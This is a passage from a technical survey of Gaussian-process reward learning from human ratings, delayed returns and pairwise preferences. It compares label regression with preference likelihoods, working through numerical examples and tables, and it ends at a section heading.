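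The simplest version has a serious flaw for an agent that has to explore. Its approximate prior variance is close to zero at steps far from every inducing point, so the model's uncertainty is lowest for the steps it has the least information about. More careful versions add the missing variance back.

### Ratings from people

In *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function* (Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues, 2015), people supplied the returns. A robot hand tried to grasp a small box weighted with metal bars, and a person rated some of the attempts on a scale from −1000 to 1000. The approach first appeared in *Active Reward Learning* (Daniel, Viering and colleagues, 2014).

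Like the later method of Bıyık and colleagues, this method puts the Gaussian process on features of a whole attempt, here the forces at the fingertips, so it doesn't need to divide credit among the steps. It requests a rating only when the predicted rating of a promising attempt is uncertain enough compared with the estimated noise in the person's answers.

The hand learned a successful grasp in all three trials of 150 attempts each. The first trial needed 6 ratings and the second 12. The third needed 27, because a thumb joint failed partway through and the robot had to find a different grip. A simple hand-written reward based on the total force led to grasps that lifted the box but didn't keep its orientation. Using only the ratings from the first trial, the robot also learned to grasp a wooden pestle. These are few ratings for a real robot, but the researchers did the rating themselves,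 and three trials give little evidence of how well other people would do.

The method of Daniel and colleagues needs few ratings in large part because it predicts the reward from features. In a simulated reaching task, they compared it with a method that predicted the reward directly from the 100 parameters of the arm's movement. The direct method had not found a good solution after 50 ratings.

Daniel and colleagues also argue against comparisons. They accept that people are better at relative judgments than at absolute ones, but object that a comparison supplies only one bit and can't express a strong preference. They cite a review by the psychologist George Miller, which estimated that people can convey 1.6 to 3.9 bits per judgment of a one-dimensional stimulus. At the upper figure, the six ratings in the first trial carried about 23 bits, which would take at least 23 comparisons to collect.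 It is uncertain how well this figure applies to robot grasps, since it comes from judgments of much simpler things.

Features that summarize a whole run can lose information about timing, as visit counts do. Olsthoorn (2017), in *Segmented active reward learning*, adapted the method to tasks in which a simulated robot arm must pass through a given point at a given moment. Olsthoorn divided each run into equal time segments and used the arm's average position in each segment as features. In one version, the person rates the whole run, and a single Gaussian process learns which segments matter by fitting a separate lengthscale to each feature. In the other, the person rates individual segments, each segment has its own Gaussian process, and the return is the sum of their predictions.

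Both versions learned simple movements in simulation. A person who rates separate stretches does part of the credit assignment by answering narrower questions. Olsthoorn argues that this could also reduce errors of judgment, because the person can concentrate on one part of the task at a time.

### Returns that arrive at the end of an episode

Many simulated environments can provide the exact total reward at the end of a run. Efroni and colleagues study agents that receive only this number, and estimate the step rewards by regularised least squares on the visit counts. Their estimate equals the posterior mean above when $K$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, so it shares no information between similar steps.

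Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation*, add a kernel. Reward redistribution means turning one delayed total into a reward for every step, so that a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can use it. The usual method trains a neural network to predict step rewards that add up to the observed return, by minimising the squared error of the sum. Xiao and Yu instead treat the reward function as a draw from a Gaussian process whose mean function $\mu_\theta$ is a neural network. Nobody observes the step rewards, so they construct a target for each step by leaving that step out:

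$$\tilde r_i = R - \sum_{t\neq i}\mu_\theta(x_t).$$

This is what remains of the return after subtracting the predicted rewards of all the other steps. They then treat the targets as noisy measurements of the step rewards and adjust the network, the kernel and the noise variance $\sigma^2$ to maximise

$$-\tfrac12(\tilde{\mathbf r}-\boldsymbol\mu)^{\top}(K_\tau+\sigma^2I)^{-1}(\tilde{\mathbf r}-\boldsymbol\mu) - \tfrac12\log\det(K_\tau+\sigma^2I),$$

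where $K_\tau$ holds the covariances among the steps of one run. The first term rewards a good fit, and the second penalises a model flexible enough to fit anything.

Suppose the network predicts 0.4 for A and 0.1 for B, and ABB returns 1. The predictions add up to 0.6, and the targets are 0.8 for A and 0.5 for each B. Every target is 0.4 above its prediction. The gaps are always equal when training computes the targets, because $\tilde r_i-\mu_\theta(x_i)$ equals the error in the predicted total, whichever step is left out. The steps' prediction errors are therefore copies of a single number, although Xiao and Yu describe their method as pooling the errors of correlated steps. The kernel changes how strongly that number affects each step.

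The leave-one-out objective gives repeated steps a smaller share of the credit than exact conditioning does. With A and B independent, unit variances and $\sigma^2=1$, it gives the A step a weight of 1/2 and each B step a weight of 1/3. If the mean function is a simple table of rewards, the weights on B add up to 2/3, against 1/2 for A. Exact conditioning on the return moves B twice as far as A, and so does the gradient of the ordinary squared error.

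It also takes a lot of computation, because each trajectory requires inverting a matrix with one row per step, so the time grows with the cube of the trajectory's length. The exact likelihood of a single return needs only the variance of the summed rewards, which is one number. Xiao and Yu reduce the computation by updating the reward model only periodically, on four trajectories at a time. The reinforcement learning algorithm receives only the network's mean prediction, without its uncertainty.

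Xiao and Yu tested the method on four tasks in which a simulated body has to move forward (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Swimmer and Walker2d). The agent received the sum of its rewards only at the end of each run. All methods learned with Soft Actor-Critic. One baseline used the delayed total unchanged, another spread it evenly over the steps, and a third fitted step rewards using random subsets of each run. Averaged over five training runs per task, the Gaussian process method did best on all four, with the most striking gain on HalfCheetah. The results are presented as learning curves, without a table of final scores.

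The choice of tasks favours methods that use a kernel. Xiao and Yu say they used only these four because modelling correlations between state-action pairs doesn't suit every task in the benchmark. *Likelihood Reward Redistribution* (Xiao and Jiao, 2025), which presents an earlier version of the method without a Gaussian process, reports how strongly each step's reward correlates with the next. The correlation was 0.54 in HalfCheetah and between 0.88 and 0.92 in the other three, but only about 0.01 to 0.02 in Reacher and Pusher, two tasks with a robot arm. A kernel may help much less in tasks like those.

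The squared exponential kernel did best on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Swimmer but worst on Walker2d, where kernels that allow rougher functions did better. Xiao and Yu suggest that the rewards in Walker2d change abruptly. The starting value of the lengthscale also mattered, although training adjusts it. HalfCheetah did best with 10 and Walker2d with a medium value. None of the experiments tested the method without the correlations, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the kernel and how much from fitting every step of a run at once.

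## Using preference labels in place of the missing returns

Gaussian conditioning requires a number for every run, but a person who compares two runs only indicates which one they prefer. *Label regression* codes that preference as +1/2 or −1/2 and uses the code in place of the missing return. Novoseller and colleagues describe two versions: the per-trajectory version gives each run its own label, and the difference version gives one label to the difference between the two runs. Their formulas are almost identical, but they estimate different things and fail in different ways.

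### One label per run or one per pair

In the per-trajectory version, the winner of each comparison gets +1/2 and the loser gets −1/2. After $N$ comparisons there are $2N$ runs, whose visit counts form the rows of $Z$, and $2N$ labels in a vector $\mathbf{y}$. Novoseller and colleagues take the posterior for noisy returns and substitute $\mathbf{y}$ for $\mathbf{R}$:

$$\text{mean} = KZ^{\top}(ZKZ^{\top}+s^2I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}.$$

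The covariance formula stays as it was, because it never contained the returns.

The difference version has one row per comparison. For pair $i$, let $\mathbf{x}_i = \mathbf{z}_{i2}-\mathbf{z}_{i1}$ be the second run's visit counts minus the first's, and let $y_i$ be the pair's preference label, which is positive if the person prefers the second run. With the vectors $\mathbf{x}_i$ as the rows of a matrix $X$,

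$$\text{mean} = KX^{\top}(XKX^{\top}+s^2I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad \text{covariance} = K-KX^{\top}(XKX^{\top}+s^2I)^{-1}XK.$$

Swapping the two runs flips the signs of both $\mathbf{x}_i$ and $y_i$, which leaves the posterior unchanged. Novoseller and colleagues use the difference version for Bayesian linear regression and the per-trajectory version for Gaussian process regression. The difference version also works for Gaussian process regression, since its formulas work with any kernel.

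The difference version is easy to justify if the link is linear. With slope $b$, the expected label is $b\,\mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\mathbf{r}$, so each label is a noisy measurement of a weighted sum of step rewards, as the regression assumes. The slope only changes the units of the rewards.

The earlier example had runs AAA and ABB, with true rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B, $K=I$ and $s^2=1$. The person prefers AAA, so the per-trajectory version replaces the returns 3 and 1 with 1/2 and −1/2. The weights on the two runs become 4.5/51 and −6.5/51, and the estimated rewards are $(3\cdot4.5-6.5)/51 = 7/51$ for A and $-13/51$ for B.

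For the difference version, subtracting ABB from AAA gives $\mathbf{x}=(2,-2)$ with a label of 1/2. The matrix to invert is the single number $8+1=9$, so the estimates are 1/9 and −1/9.

| Posterior quantity | Per trajectory | On the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of $r_A$ | 7/51 ≈ 0.14 | 1/9 ≈ 0.11 |
| Mean of $r_B$ | −13/51 ≈ −0.25 | −1/9 ≈ −0.11 |
| Variance of $r_A$ | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| Variance of $r_B$ | 0.22 | 0.56 |
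| Variance of $(r_A+r_B)/\sqrt2$ | 0.12 | 1 |
| Variance of $(r_A-r_B)/\sqrt2$ | 0.20 | 0.11 |

Both versions correctly rank A above B. They differ on the common level of the two rewards (fifth row), which had a prior variance of 1. Comparing runs of equal length gives no information about that level, because adding 10 to both rewards adds 30 to both returns and doesn't change the person's choice. The difference version keeps the variance at 1. The per-trajectory version lowers it to 0.12, the same value as with two measured returns, but a one-bit label can't justify that much certainty.

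The false certainty arises because the labels in every pair are coded to add up to zero, so the regression fits rewards that make the average return zero. Repeating the comparison strengthens the effect. If the person prefers AAA every time, the estimates approach 1/6 and −1/3, which give the two runs returns of 1/2 and −1/2, and the variance of the common level shrinks towards zero.

This can mislead an agent even if all runs have the same length. Suppose a third kind of step, C, has an independent reward with variance 1 and appears in neither run. The comparison provides no information about the gap between C's reward and the average reward of A and B, so the variance of that gap should stay at 1.5. The difference version keeps it at 1.5, but the per-trajectory version reduces it to 1.06. An agent that explores where it is uncertain then has less reason to try C.

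The per-trajectory version also counts each answer twice. It treats the two labels of a pair as separate measurements with independent errors, although each is the negative of the other. Subtracting the pair's average visit counts from both rows of $Z$ would leave $\pm\mathbf{x}/2$, so both rows would express the same equation. This would give the difference version with a label of 1 and a noise variance of $2s^2$.

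### Comparisons as linear queries

Lindner and colleagues arrive at the difference version by a more general route. They define a *linear reward query* as a set of states $s_1,\ldots,s_n$ with weights $c_1,\ldots,c_n$, whose answer is

$$y = \sum_{j=1}^{n} c_j\, r(s_j) + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise. As with measured returns, the posterior after any such answer is still a Gaussian process. A question about a run's return has all weights equal to 1. A comparison of two states has the weights 1 and −1. For two runs, the weights are the differences in visit counts, so the query is a row of $X$.

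People usually give a binary answer to a comparison. Lindner and colleagues code it as 1 or −1 and suggest the model

$$P(y=1) = \frac{1+r(s_a)-r(s_b)}{2},$$

assuming that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The average answer is then exactly $r(s_a)-r(s_b)$. The noise around that average can take only two values for a given pair of states, but it is bounded, and they approximate it with Gaussian noise. Apart from the coding, this is the linear link with a slope of 1/2.

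They add that comparisons of trajectories work analogously, but the formula can then give probabilities above 1, because two states can differ by at most 1 and two runs of $h$ steps by as much as $h$. For the careful and the hurried run with the cup, which differ by 3, it would give a probability of 2. The slope therefore has to shrink as the runs get longer. If runs have 50 steps and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the slope can be at most 0.01, and a person would prefer a run that is better by 5 only 55% of the time. A linear link doesn't fit a person who can easily tell such runs apart. In simulations by Novoseller and colleagues, a slope small enough to keep every probability valid made the answers noisier than in any of their logistic settings.

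The approximation lets an algorithm evaluate candidate comparisons in advance, as it can with measured returns. Lindner and colleagues used the linear model in a simulated driving task for which earlier work had used nonlinear models. The reward weights in that task came from a Gaussian distribution, which is unbounded, so the differences in return could fall outside the range the probability formula needs.

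### What the label of a single run measures

A run's own label depends on which run it met, so it isn't a measurement of that run's return alone. Its average value follows from the link function by a short derivation. Write the probability of preferring the run with the larger return by $\Delta$ as $\tfrac12+g(\Delta)$, and suppose that every opponent comes independently from the same pool. Then

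$$\mathbb{E}[\text{label of }\tau] = P(\tau\text{ wins})-\tfrac12 = \mathbb{E}_{\tau'}\big[g\big(R(\tau)-R(\tau')\big)\big],$$

where $\tau'$ is a random opponent. The average label is the run's win rate against the pool, minus 1/2.

With a linear link, $g(\Delta)=b\Delta$, this becomes $b\,(R(\tau)-\bar R)$, where $\bar R$ is the average return in the pool. The label is then an affine function of the return, meaning a multiple of it plus a constant. If every run has $h$ steps, the regression can absorb the constant by shifting all the step rewards, because

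$$b\,(R(\tau)-\bar R) = \sum_{t=1}^{h} b\left(r(x_t)-\frac{\bar R}{h}\right).$$

With enough varied data, the estimated reward of each step therefore approaches $b\,(r(x)-\bar R/h)$. These estimates rank the steps correctly and preserve the ratios between their reward differences. They are zero for a step with the pool's average reward, which explains why the per-trajectory version becomes so certain about the level of the rewards.

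When runs differ in length, no shift of the step rewards can absorb the constant. Suppose every step costs 1, and the pool contains equal numbers of runs with 100, 200 and 300 steps. With a slope of 0.001, their average labels are 0.1, 0 and −0.1. The best single step reward through these labels is

$$\frac{100\cdot0.1+200\cdot0-300\cdot0.1}{100^2+200^2+300^2} = -\frac{1}{7000},$$

which is only a seventh of the correct value, −1/1000. Regression on differences gives −1/1000 exactly. With only one kind of step, the error wouldn't matter, since it only changes the scale. But if the agent also has to weigh time against a spill, an underestimate of the time cost can lead it to choose the wrong policy. Adding a constant term to the per-trajectory regression would fix this. Mountain Car is a task of this kind, because its runs end as soon as the car reaches the goal.

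A nonlinear link distorts the win rates even if all runs have the same length. The table shows this for a logistic link with temperature 1 and a pool in which half the runs return 0 and half return 10. The first column gives a run's return, the second gives its average label, and the third gives the average label it would have under a linear link with slope 0.05.

| Return | Average label, logistic link | Average label, linear link |
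|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 3 | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Under the logistic link, raising the return from 0 to 3 adds 0.23 to the label, but raising it from 3 to 7 adds only 0.05. Runs in the middle beat nearly all the poor runs and lose to nearly all the good ones, so they have almost the same win rate. The labels still rank the runs correctly, but they are no longer sums of fixed step rewards. The regression therefore fits a straight line to a curved relationship, and the step rewards it finds depend on which runs are in the pool.

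### When the opponents change

The derivation assumed a fixed pool, but a learning agent produces both runs in each comparison, so the pool changes as its policy improves. Suppose O is the best run, M a mediocre one and P a poor one, and the person never makes a mistake. O and M each beat P once. The agent then settles on O, so the next ten comparisons are between two copies of O. Each gives +1/2 to one copy and −1/2 to the other. O now has 21 labels averaging 0.02, while M has one label of 0.5, so the per-trajectory version ranks M above O.

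In the difference version, a comparison between two copies of O has $\mathbf{x}=\mathbf{0}$, so it doesn't change the posterior. O and M remain tied, which is reasonable because nobody has compared them and both were preferred to the same alternative.

Researchers studied this problem earlier in dueling bandits, where a learner repeatedly picks two options from a fixed set and observes only which one a user prefers. In *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014) treat wins as numerical rewards so that ordinary bandit algorithms can learn from them. They assume a linear link and note that comparing the best option with itself gives a random, uninformative result.

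Their algorithm Doubler divides time into periods, each twice as long as the last, and keeps the pool of opponents fixed within each period. One side picks at random from the options that the other side played in the previous period, and the other side learns from its wins against these picks. The algorithm clears its memory when a new period starts, because the old wins came from a different pool. This is a drawback when people judge the trajectories, because each restart discards answers that took them time to give.

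*Multi-dueling Bandits with Dependent Arms* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2017) lets both sides adapt and keeps all the data. Its KernelSelfSparring algorithm puts a single Gaussian process on the options, draws both contestants from it, and updates it with a 1 for the winner and a 0 for the loser. These labels are the bandit counterpart of per-trajectory labels. As the algorithm settles on the best option, that option also becomes the opponent more often. Each option's estimate should then approach its probability of beating the best one, which is 1/2 for the best option and less for all others.

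Sui and colleagues prove that the learner converges to the best option when each option has its own independent model. They have no such proof for the Gaussian process version. The proof also needs a condition they call approximate linearity. For options $i$, $j$ and $k$, in order from best to worst, there must be a fixed $\gamma>0$ such that

$$\phi(i,k)-\phi(j,k) \ge \gamma\,\phi(i,j),$$

where $\phi(i,j)$ is the probability that $i$ beats $j$, minus 1/2. In words, replacing $j$ with the better option $i$ must noticeably raise the win rate against the weak option $k$.

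A person who never errs violates this condition. O and M both always beat P, so replacing M with O gains nothing, even though O's advantage over M is as large as possible. A logistic link satisfies the condition on any bounded range of returns, but sometimes only weakly. With temperature 1 and returns of 6, 3 and 0, the best option beats the worst 99.8% of the time, and the middle option beats the worst 95.3% of the time. This gain of 4.5 percentage points is only about a tenth of the best option's advantage over the middle one.

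An agent that keeps exploring can correct the mistake about O and M. It is more likely to try M again because M's label is high. If M is then compared with O and loses, M's average falls to 0 and O's rises to 0.05, which restores the right order. The agent can't make this correction when all the comparisons were collected in advance.

The bandit experiments also show that win labels can work well. In simulations with 30 options and answers drawn from a logistic model, KernelSelfSparring did much better than BOPPER, an earlier method that fits a Gaussian process to the outcomes of all possible pairs. But each option was a single point, so the algorithm never had to divide a win among the steps of a run.

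### Regression on differences with a nonlinear link

The difference version doesn't need a pool of opponents, but its simple justification assumes a linear link. A classical result shows that the method can sometimes work without that assumption. Thrampoulidis and Rawat (2017), in *Lifting high-dimensional nonlinear models with Gaussian regressors*, credit Brillinger (1982) with proving that if the inputs are Gaussian, ordinary least squares recovers the true coefficients up to a constant factor, whatever the link, provided that factor isn't zero. Plan and Vershynin (2015), in *The generalized Lasso with non-linear observations*, extend the result to problems with many unknowns and cover the extreme case in which each observation is only a sign.

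The argument is short. Let $u=\mathbf{x}^{\top}\mathbf{r}$ be the difference in return. The expected label depends on $\mathbf{x}$ only through $u$ and equals $g(u)$. If $\mathbf{x}$ is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, one can split it into a part proportional to $u$ and a remainder independent of $u$:

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\Sigma\mathbf{r}}{\mathbb{E}[u^2]}\,u + \text{remainder}.$$

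The remainder contains no information about the label, so it averages out when one multiplies $\mathbf{x}$ by $y$. With unlimited data, least squares therefore gives

$$\Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[y\,\mathbf{x}] = \mu\,\mathbf{r}, \qquad \mu = \frac{\mathbb{E}[g(u)\,u]}{\mathbb{E}[u^2]}.$$

If all runs have the same length, $\Sigma$ has no ordinary inverse, because the entries of $\mathbf{x}$ always sum to zero. The result then holds only for the differences between rewards, not for their common level.

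The same calculation works as long as the remainder has mean zero at every value of $u$. This is true of every elliptical distribution centred at zero, meaning one whose density, like a Gaussian's, is constant on ellipsoids.

Thrampoulidis and Rawat point out that least squares fails when $\mu=0$, for instance when the link gives the same result for $u$ and $-u$. A preference link avoids this problem because a person is more likely to choose the better run. This means $g(u)$ and $u$ have the same sign, and $\mu$ is positive unless every answer is a coin flip. With return differences scaled to a variance of 1, $\mu$ is about 0.40 for a person who never errs and about 0.21 for a logistic link with temperature 1.

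The factor $\mu$ is generally unknown, so the scale of the rewards is too. *Uniform Recovery of Structured Signals from Nonlinear Observations* (2026) explains that an unknown link absorbs the length of the coefficient vector. The direction is enough for planning because multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best.

Plan and Vershynin also bound the error for a finite number of observations. With $d$ unknowns and $m$ one-bit answers, it shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/m}$, provided $m$ is at least some constant multiple of $d$. For the 300 state-action pairs of the kitchen floor, this means at least hundreds of comparisons. Fewer suffice if the reward vector has a simple structure. For example, if only $k$ of the rewards are nonzero and the method exploits this sparsity, roughly $k\log(d/k)$ replaces $d$. Their theorems constrain the solution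 to a fixed set instead of giving it a Gaussian process prior, so they don't show how many comparisons a kernel would save.

### Whether visit counts meet the condition

Visit counts are whole numbers, so they are never exactly Gaussian. But if a run is long and the agent keeps returning to the same states, the counts are approximately Gaussian by the central limit theorem for Markov chains. The difference in counts between two independent runs of the same policy is centred at zero.

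A small example shows how much the length of the runs matters. Suppose steps A, B and C are worth 10, 1 and 0, each step of every run is equally likely to be any of the three, and the person never errs. The gap between A and B is then nine times the gap between B and C. If runs have only one step, regression on differences estimates the two gaps as equal even with unlimited data, because the labels show the order of the three steps but not the distances between them. With two steps per run, the estimated ratio rises to 1.6, and it approaches the correct value of 9 as the runs get longer.

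Many tasks stay far from this limit. The cup robot sets the cup down at most once per run, so that count is 0 or 1 however long the run is. A learning agent also uses many different policies, and even if each policy's counts are close to Gaussian, a mixture of Gaussians with different shapes is generally not elliptical. In a deterministic environment, an agent that mostly uses a few policies generates only a few distinct difference vectors.

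The resulting error can reverse a decision. Suppose A is worth 1, C is worth 0.8 and B is worth 0, and the person answers according to a logistic link with temperature 1. The data consist of many comparisons of AAA with BBB and many of CBB with BBB.

| Comparison | True difference in return | Average label | Estimated reward relative to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA against BBB | 3 | 0.45 | A: 0.45/3 = 0.15 |
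| CBB against BBB | 0.8 | 0.19 | C: 0.19/1 = 0.19 |

The regression ranks C above A, so an agent that uses its estimates will choose CCC (return 2.4) over AAA (return 3). More answers to the same two questions only increase the regression's confidence in this wrong order. This happens because the labels level off for large differences in return, and the regression spreads a nearly saturated label over three steps. With a linear link of slope 0.1, the average labels would be 0.3 and 0.08, and the estimates for A and C would be 0.1 and 0.08, which is the right order. Comparing AAA directly with CCC would also push the estimates towards the right order.

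### What the posterior variance leaves out

Even when the estimated direction is right, the posterior variance isn't a reliable measure of how much has been learned from the labels. Label regression assigns every label the same noise variance $s^2$, but the true variance of a ±1/2 label is $\tfrac14-g(\Delta)^2$. This is 0.25 for two equally good runs and, with a logistic link of temperature 1, 0.045 for runs with $\Delta=3$.

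The variance also doesn't depend on how people answered. Suppose ten people compare AAA with ABB, with $K=I$ and $s^2=1$. If all ten prefer AAA, the difference version estimates the gap in return at 0.49 with a standard deviation of 0.31. If they split evenly, the estimate is 0 with the same standard deviation. But an even split suggests that the two runs are about equally good, whereas ten unanimous answers mainly show that the gap is not small. The gap could then be 5 or 50, but more unanimous answers would never raise the estimate above 0.5.

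Novoseller and colleagues think that modeling the probability of each answer is better justified in theory for preference data. Such a model does not have this kind of ceiling, but its posterior is no longer Gaussian.

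## Modelling the comparison itself

A *preference likelihood* treats each preference label as a random event whose probability depends on the unobserved difference in return between the two trajectories, so it needs no substitute for the missing returns. The posterior then gives more weight to step rewards that make the observed labels likely. The Gaussian process prior is unchanged.

### From single items to whole runs

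Chu and Ghahramani's method for single items treats the answers as independent given the items' worths, so their joint probability is the product of their individual probabilities. The probability of each answer depends only on the worth of the preferred item minus the worth of the other.

Novoseller and colleagues extend this to trajectories by replacing the two worths with two sums of step rewards. For each comparison, let $\mathbf{x}_i$ be the visit counts of the preferred run minus those of the rejected run. The posterior is then

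$$p(\mathbf{r}\mid\mathcal{D}) \propto \exp\left(-\tfrac12\mathbf{r}^{\top}K^{-1}\mathbf{r}\right)\prod_{i=1}^{N}F\left(\frac{\mathbf{r}^{\top}\mathbf{x}_i}{c}\right),$$

where $F$ is the link function, rising from 0 to 1, and $c$ sets how noisy the answers are. For single items, $\mathbf{x}_i$ has one entry of 1 and one of −1. For runs, the entries can be any whole numbers.

The likelihood depends on the rewards only through the gaps $\mathbf{r}^{\top}\mathbf{x}_i$. Many reward vectors produce the same gaps, and the prior determines how plausible each vector is. Credit assignment therefore works as it did with measured returns, except that the size of each gap is now uncertain too.

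### One peak

The product of link values isn't Gaussian in $\mathbf{r}$, so the posterior isn't either. The *Laplace approximation* replaces it with a Gaussian centred on its peak. To find the peak, one minimises the negative logarithm of the posterior, leaving out constants:

$$S(\mathbf{r}) = \tfrac12\mathbf{r}^{\top}K^{-1}\mathbf{r} - \sum_{i=1}^{N}\log F(z_i), \qquad z_i=\frac{\mathbf{r}^{\top}\mathbf{x}_i}{c}.$$

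The first term penalises rewards that the prior considers unlikely, and the second penalises rewards that make the answers surprising.

This search is easy if $S$ is convex, because a convex function has no false minima. The second derivative of $-\log F(z)$ is

$$w(z)=\left(\frac{F'(z)}{F(z)}\right)^2-\frac{F''(z)}{F(z)},$$

and the matrix of second derivatives of $S$ is

$$K^{-1}+\Lambda,\qquad \Lambda=\frac{1}{c^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w(z_i)\,\mathbf{x}_i\mathbf{x}_i^{\top}.$$

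For any direction $\mathbf{v}$, the matrix $\mathbf{x}_i\mathbf{x}_i^{\top}$ contributes $(\mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{x}_i)^2$, which is never negative. It is therefore enough that $w$ is never negative. For the logistic link, $w(z)=F(z)(1-F(z))$. For the probit link, $w(z)=\lambda(\lambda+z)$, where $\lambda$ is the standard Gaussian density at $z$ divided by $\Phi(z)$. Both are positive everywhere. (Novoseller and colleagues state the condition without the square on the first term, although their curvature formula includes it.)

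The prior term makes the minimum unique. Without it, adding the same constant to every reward would leave $S$ unchanged whenever all runs have the same length, and the best-fitting reward gap would be infinite if every answer to a question agreed.

At the minimum the slope of $S$ is zero, which for the logistic link gives

$$\hat{\mathbf{r}} = \frac{1}{c}\,K\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-\hat p_i)\,\mathbf{x}_i.$$

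Here $\hat p_i$ is the probability of the observed answer under the peak rewards $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$. Each comparison raises the rewards of the steps in the preferred run relative to those in the other run, with weight $1-\hat p_i$, the probability of the opposite answer, so answers that the fitted rewards already explain well have little influence. Because $\hat p_i$ depends on $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, one solves the equation iteratively, for example with Newton's method.

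### The curvature gives the uncertainty

Close to its peak, the posterior falls off at a rate set by the second derivatives of $S$. The Laplace approximation therefore uses the inverse of $K^{-1}+\Lambda$ as the covariance. With the vectors $\mathbf{x}_i$ as the rows of $X$, an equivalent form is

$$\text{covariance}=K-KX^{\top}(XKX^{\top}+D)^{-1}XK,$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $c^2/w(z_i)$, evaluated at the peak. This is the covariance formula of label regression on differences, except that each comparison has its own noise variance in place of the shared $s^2$. With a logistic link and $c=1$, that variance is 4 when the two runs seem equally good and about 22 when one seems better by 3.

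The logistic and probit links give different weights to unexpected answers. The logistic weight is the same whether the person chose the run with the higher predicted reward or the other one, about 0.10 for a scaled gap of 2. At the same gap, the probit weight is 0.11 if the person chose the run with the higher predicted reward and 0.89 if not, so an unexpected answer sharpens the posterior much more than an expected one.

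Novoseller and colleagues multiply the covariance by a constant $\alpha$ before drawing reward vectors from the Gaussian. A larger $\alpha$ makes the agent explore more. Unless $\alpha$ is 1, the draws don't come from the approximate posterior, and their spread partly reflects how $\alpha$ was tuned.

### Logistic regression as a special case

With a lengthscale of zero, $K=\lambda I$. If the link is also logistic with $c=1$, the objective becomes

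$$S(\mathbf{r})=\frac{1}{2\lambda}\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert^2+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\left(1+e^{-\mathbf{r}^{\top}\mathbf{x}_i}\right).$$

This is Bayesian logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a list of numbers. The inputs are differences in visit counts, the coefficients are step rewards, and the first term is the usual penalty on large coefficients. Many of Novoseller and colleagues' experiments with the preference model fall under this case.

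Take AAA and ABB once more, with $\lambda=1$, and suppose the person prefers AAA. Then $\mathbf{x}=(2,-2)$, and by symmetry the peak has the form $(t,-t)$. The gap in return is $4t$, and the peak equation becomes

$$t=\frac{2}{1+e^{4t}}.$$

Its solution is $t\approx0.37$, so the estimated rewards are 0.37 for A and −0.37 for B. The gap in return is 1.48, which gives the observed answer a probability of 0.81.

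The weight is $0.81\times0.19\approx0.15$. The squared length of $\mathbf{x}$ is 8, so the curvature along the compared direction rises from 1 to $1+8\times0.15\approx2.2$, and the variance of $(r_A-r_B)/\sqrt2$ falls from 1 to about 0.45. The variance of the common level, $(r_A+r_B)/\sqrt2$, stays at 1 because the comparison depends only on the difference between the rewards.

The preference model's rewards are in log-odds units, so its larger estimate for A doesn't imply a stronger preference for A than the 1/9 estimated by label regression on differences. A gap of 1.48 means odds of 4.4 to 1 in favour of AAA, and replacing one B with an A multiplies the odds by about 2.1. In label regression, the gap of 4/9 is an expected label, which corresponds to a 94% chance of preferring AAA. A prior variance chosen for one scale is therefore generally wrong for the other.

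### Agreement and disagreement

Label regression left the same uncertainty after ten unanimous answers as after ten evenly split ones, but with a preference likelihood the uncertainty differs. The table gives the estimated gap in return between AAA and ABB, plus or minus one standard deviation, with the same settings as before. The last column comes from integrating the posterior numerically, which is possible here because only one direction matters.

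| Answers | Label regression | Logistic link, Laplace | Logistic link, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, for AAA | 0.44 ± 0.94 | 1.5 ± 1.9 | 1.9 ± 2.1 |
| 10, all for AAA | 0.49 ± 0.31 | 3.2 ± 1.4 | 3.8 ± 1.6 |
| 10, evenly split | 0 ± 0.31 | 0 ± 0.62 | 0 ± 0.65 |

An even split rules out a large gap in either direction, whereas unanimous answers rule out a large gap in favour of ABB but barely constrain how far ahead AAA is. The standard deviation is therefore more than twice as large when the answers are unanimous. The estimate can also rise above 0.5, and a hundred unanimous answers would raise the Laplace estimate to 5.1.

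This flexibility makes the posterior covariance depend on the answer, so choosing the next comparison requires considering both possible answers to each candidate.

### What the link has to get right

The preference likelihood also corrects label regression's wrong ranking of A and C. In that example, the true rewards were 1 for A, 0.8 for C and 0 for B, and the comparisons were AAA with BBB and CBB with BBB. A logistic likelihood converts the observed frequencies of 95% and 69% back into reward gaps of 3 and 0.8. Dividing these gaps by the number of steps that differ, three and one respectively, recovers the true rewards of 1 for A and 0.8 for C.

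The repair relies on the person answering according to that curve. Suppose the person picks at random a fifth of the time. The frequencies drop to 86% and 65%, which the logistic model converts to gaps of 1.83 and 0.63. The estimates become 0.61 for A and 0.63 for C, so C is again wrongly ranked above A. If the person picks at random a tenth of the time, the rate that Christiano and colleagues assumed, the order stays correct, but A's lead shrinks to 0.05.

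One can add such lapses to the link, as Christiano and colleagues did, but then $S$ may have several minima. With lapses, $F$ never falls below a fixed positive number, so $-\log F$ is bounded, and a bounded function can't be convex over the whole line unless it is constant. The prior may still give $S$ a single minimum, but this is no longer guaranteed in general.

Multiplying the answers' probabilities also assumes that the errors are independent. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2024), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, point out that this assumption can fail under the noise model behind the probit link. If a person forms one noisy impression of an item and uses it in every comparison, all those answers share the same error. In their simulation, 80 comparisons among 16 room temperatures shared errors like this. A model that treated the errors as independent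 fitted the noise and clearly underestimated its uncertainty. A model with an explicit error term for each temperature avoided the problem.

For trajectories, the difference between the two models matters when one run appears in many comparisons, for instance when a designer compares a single reference run with all the others. If each run appears in only one comparison, the two models are equivalent.

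### The exact posterior with a probit link

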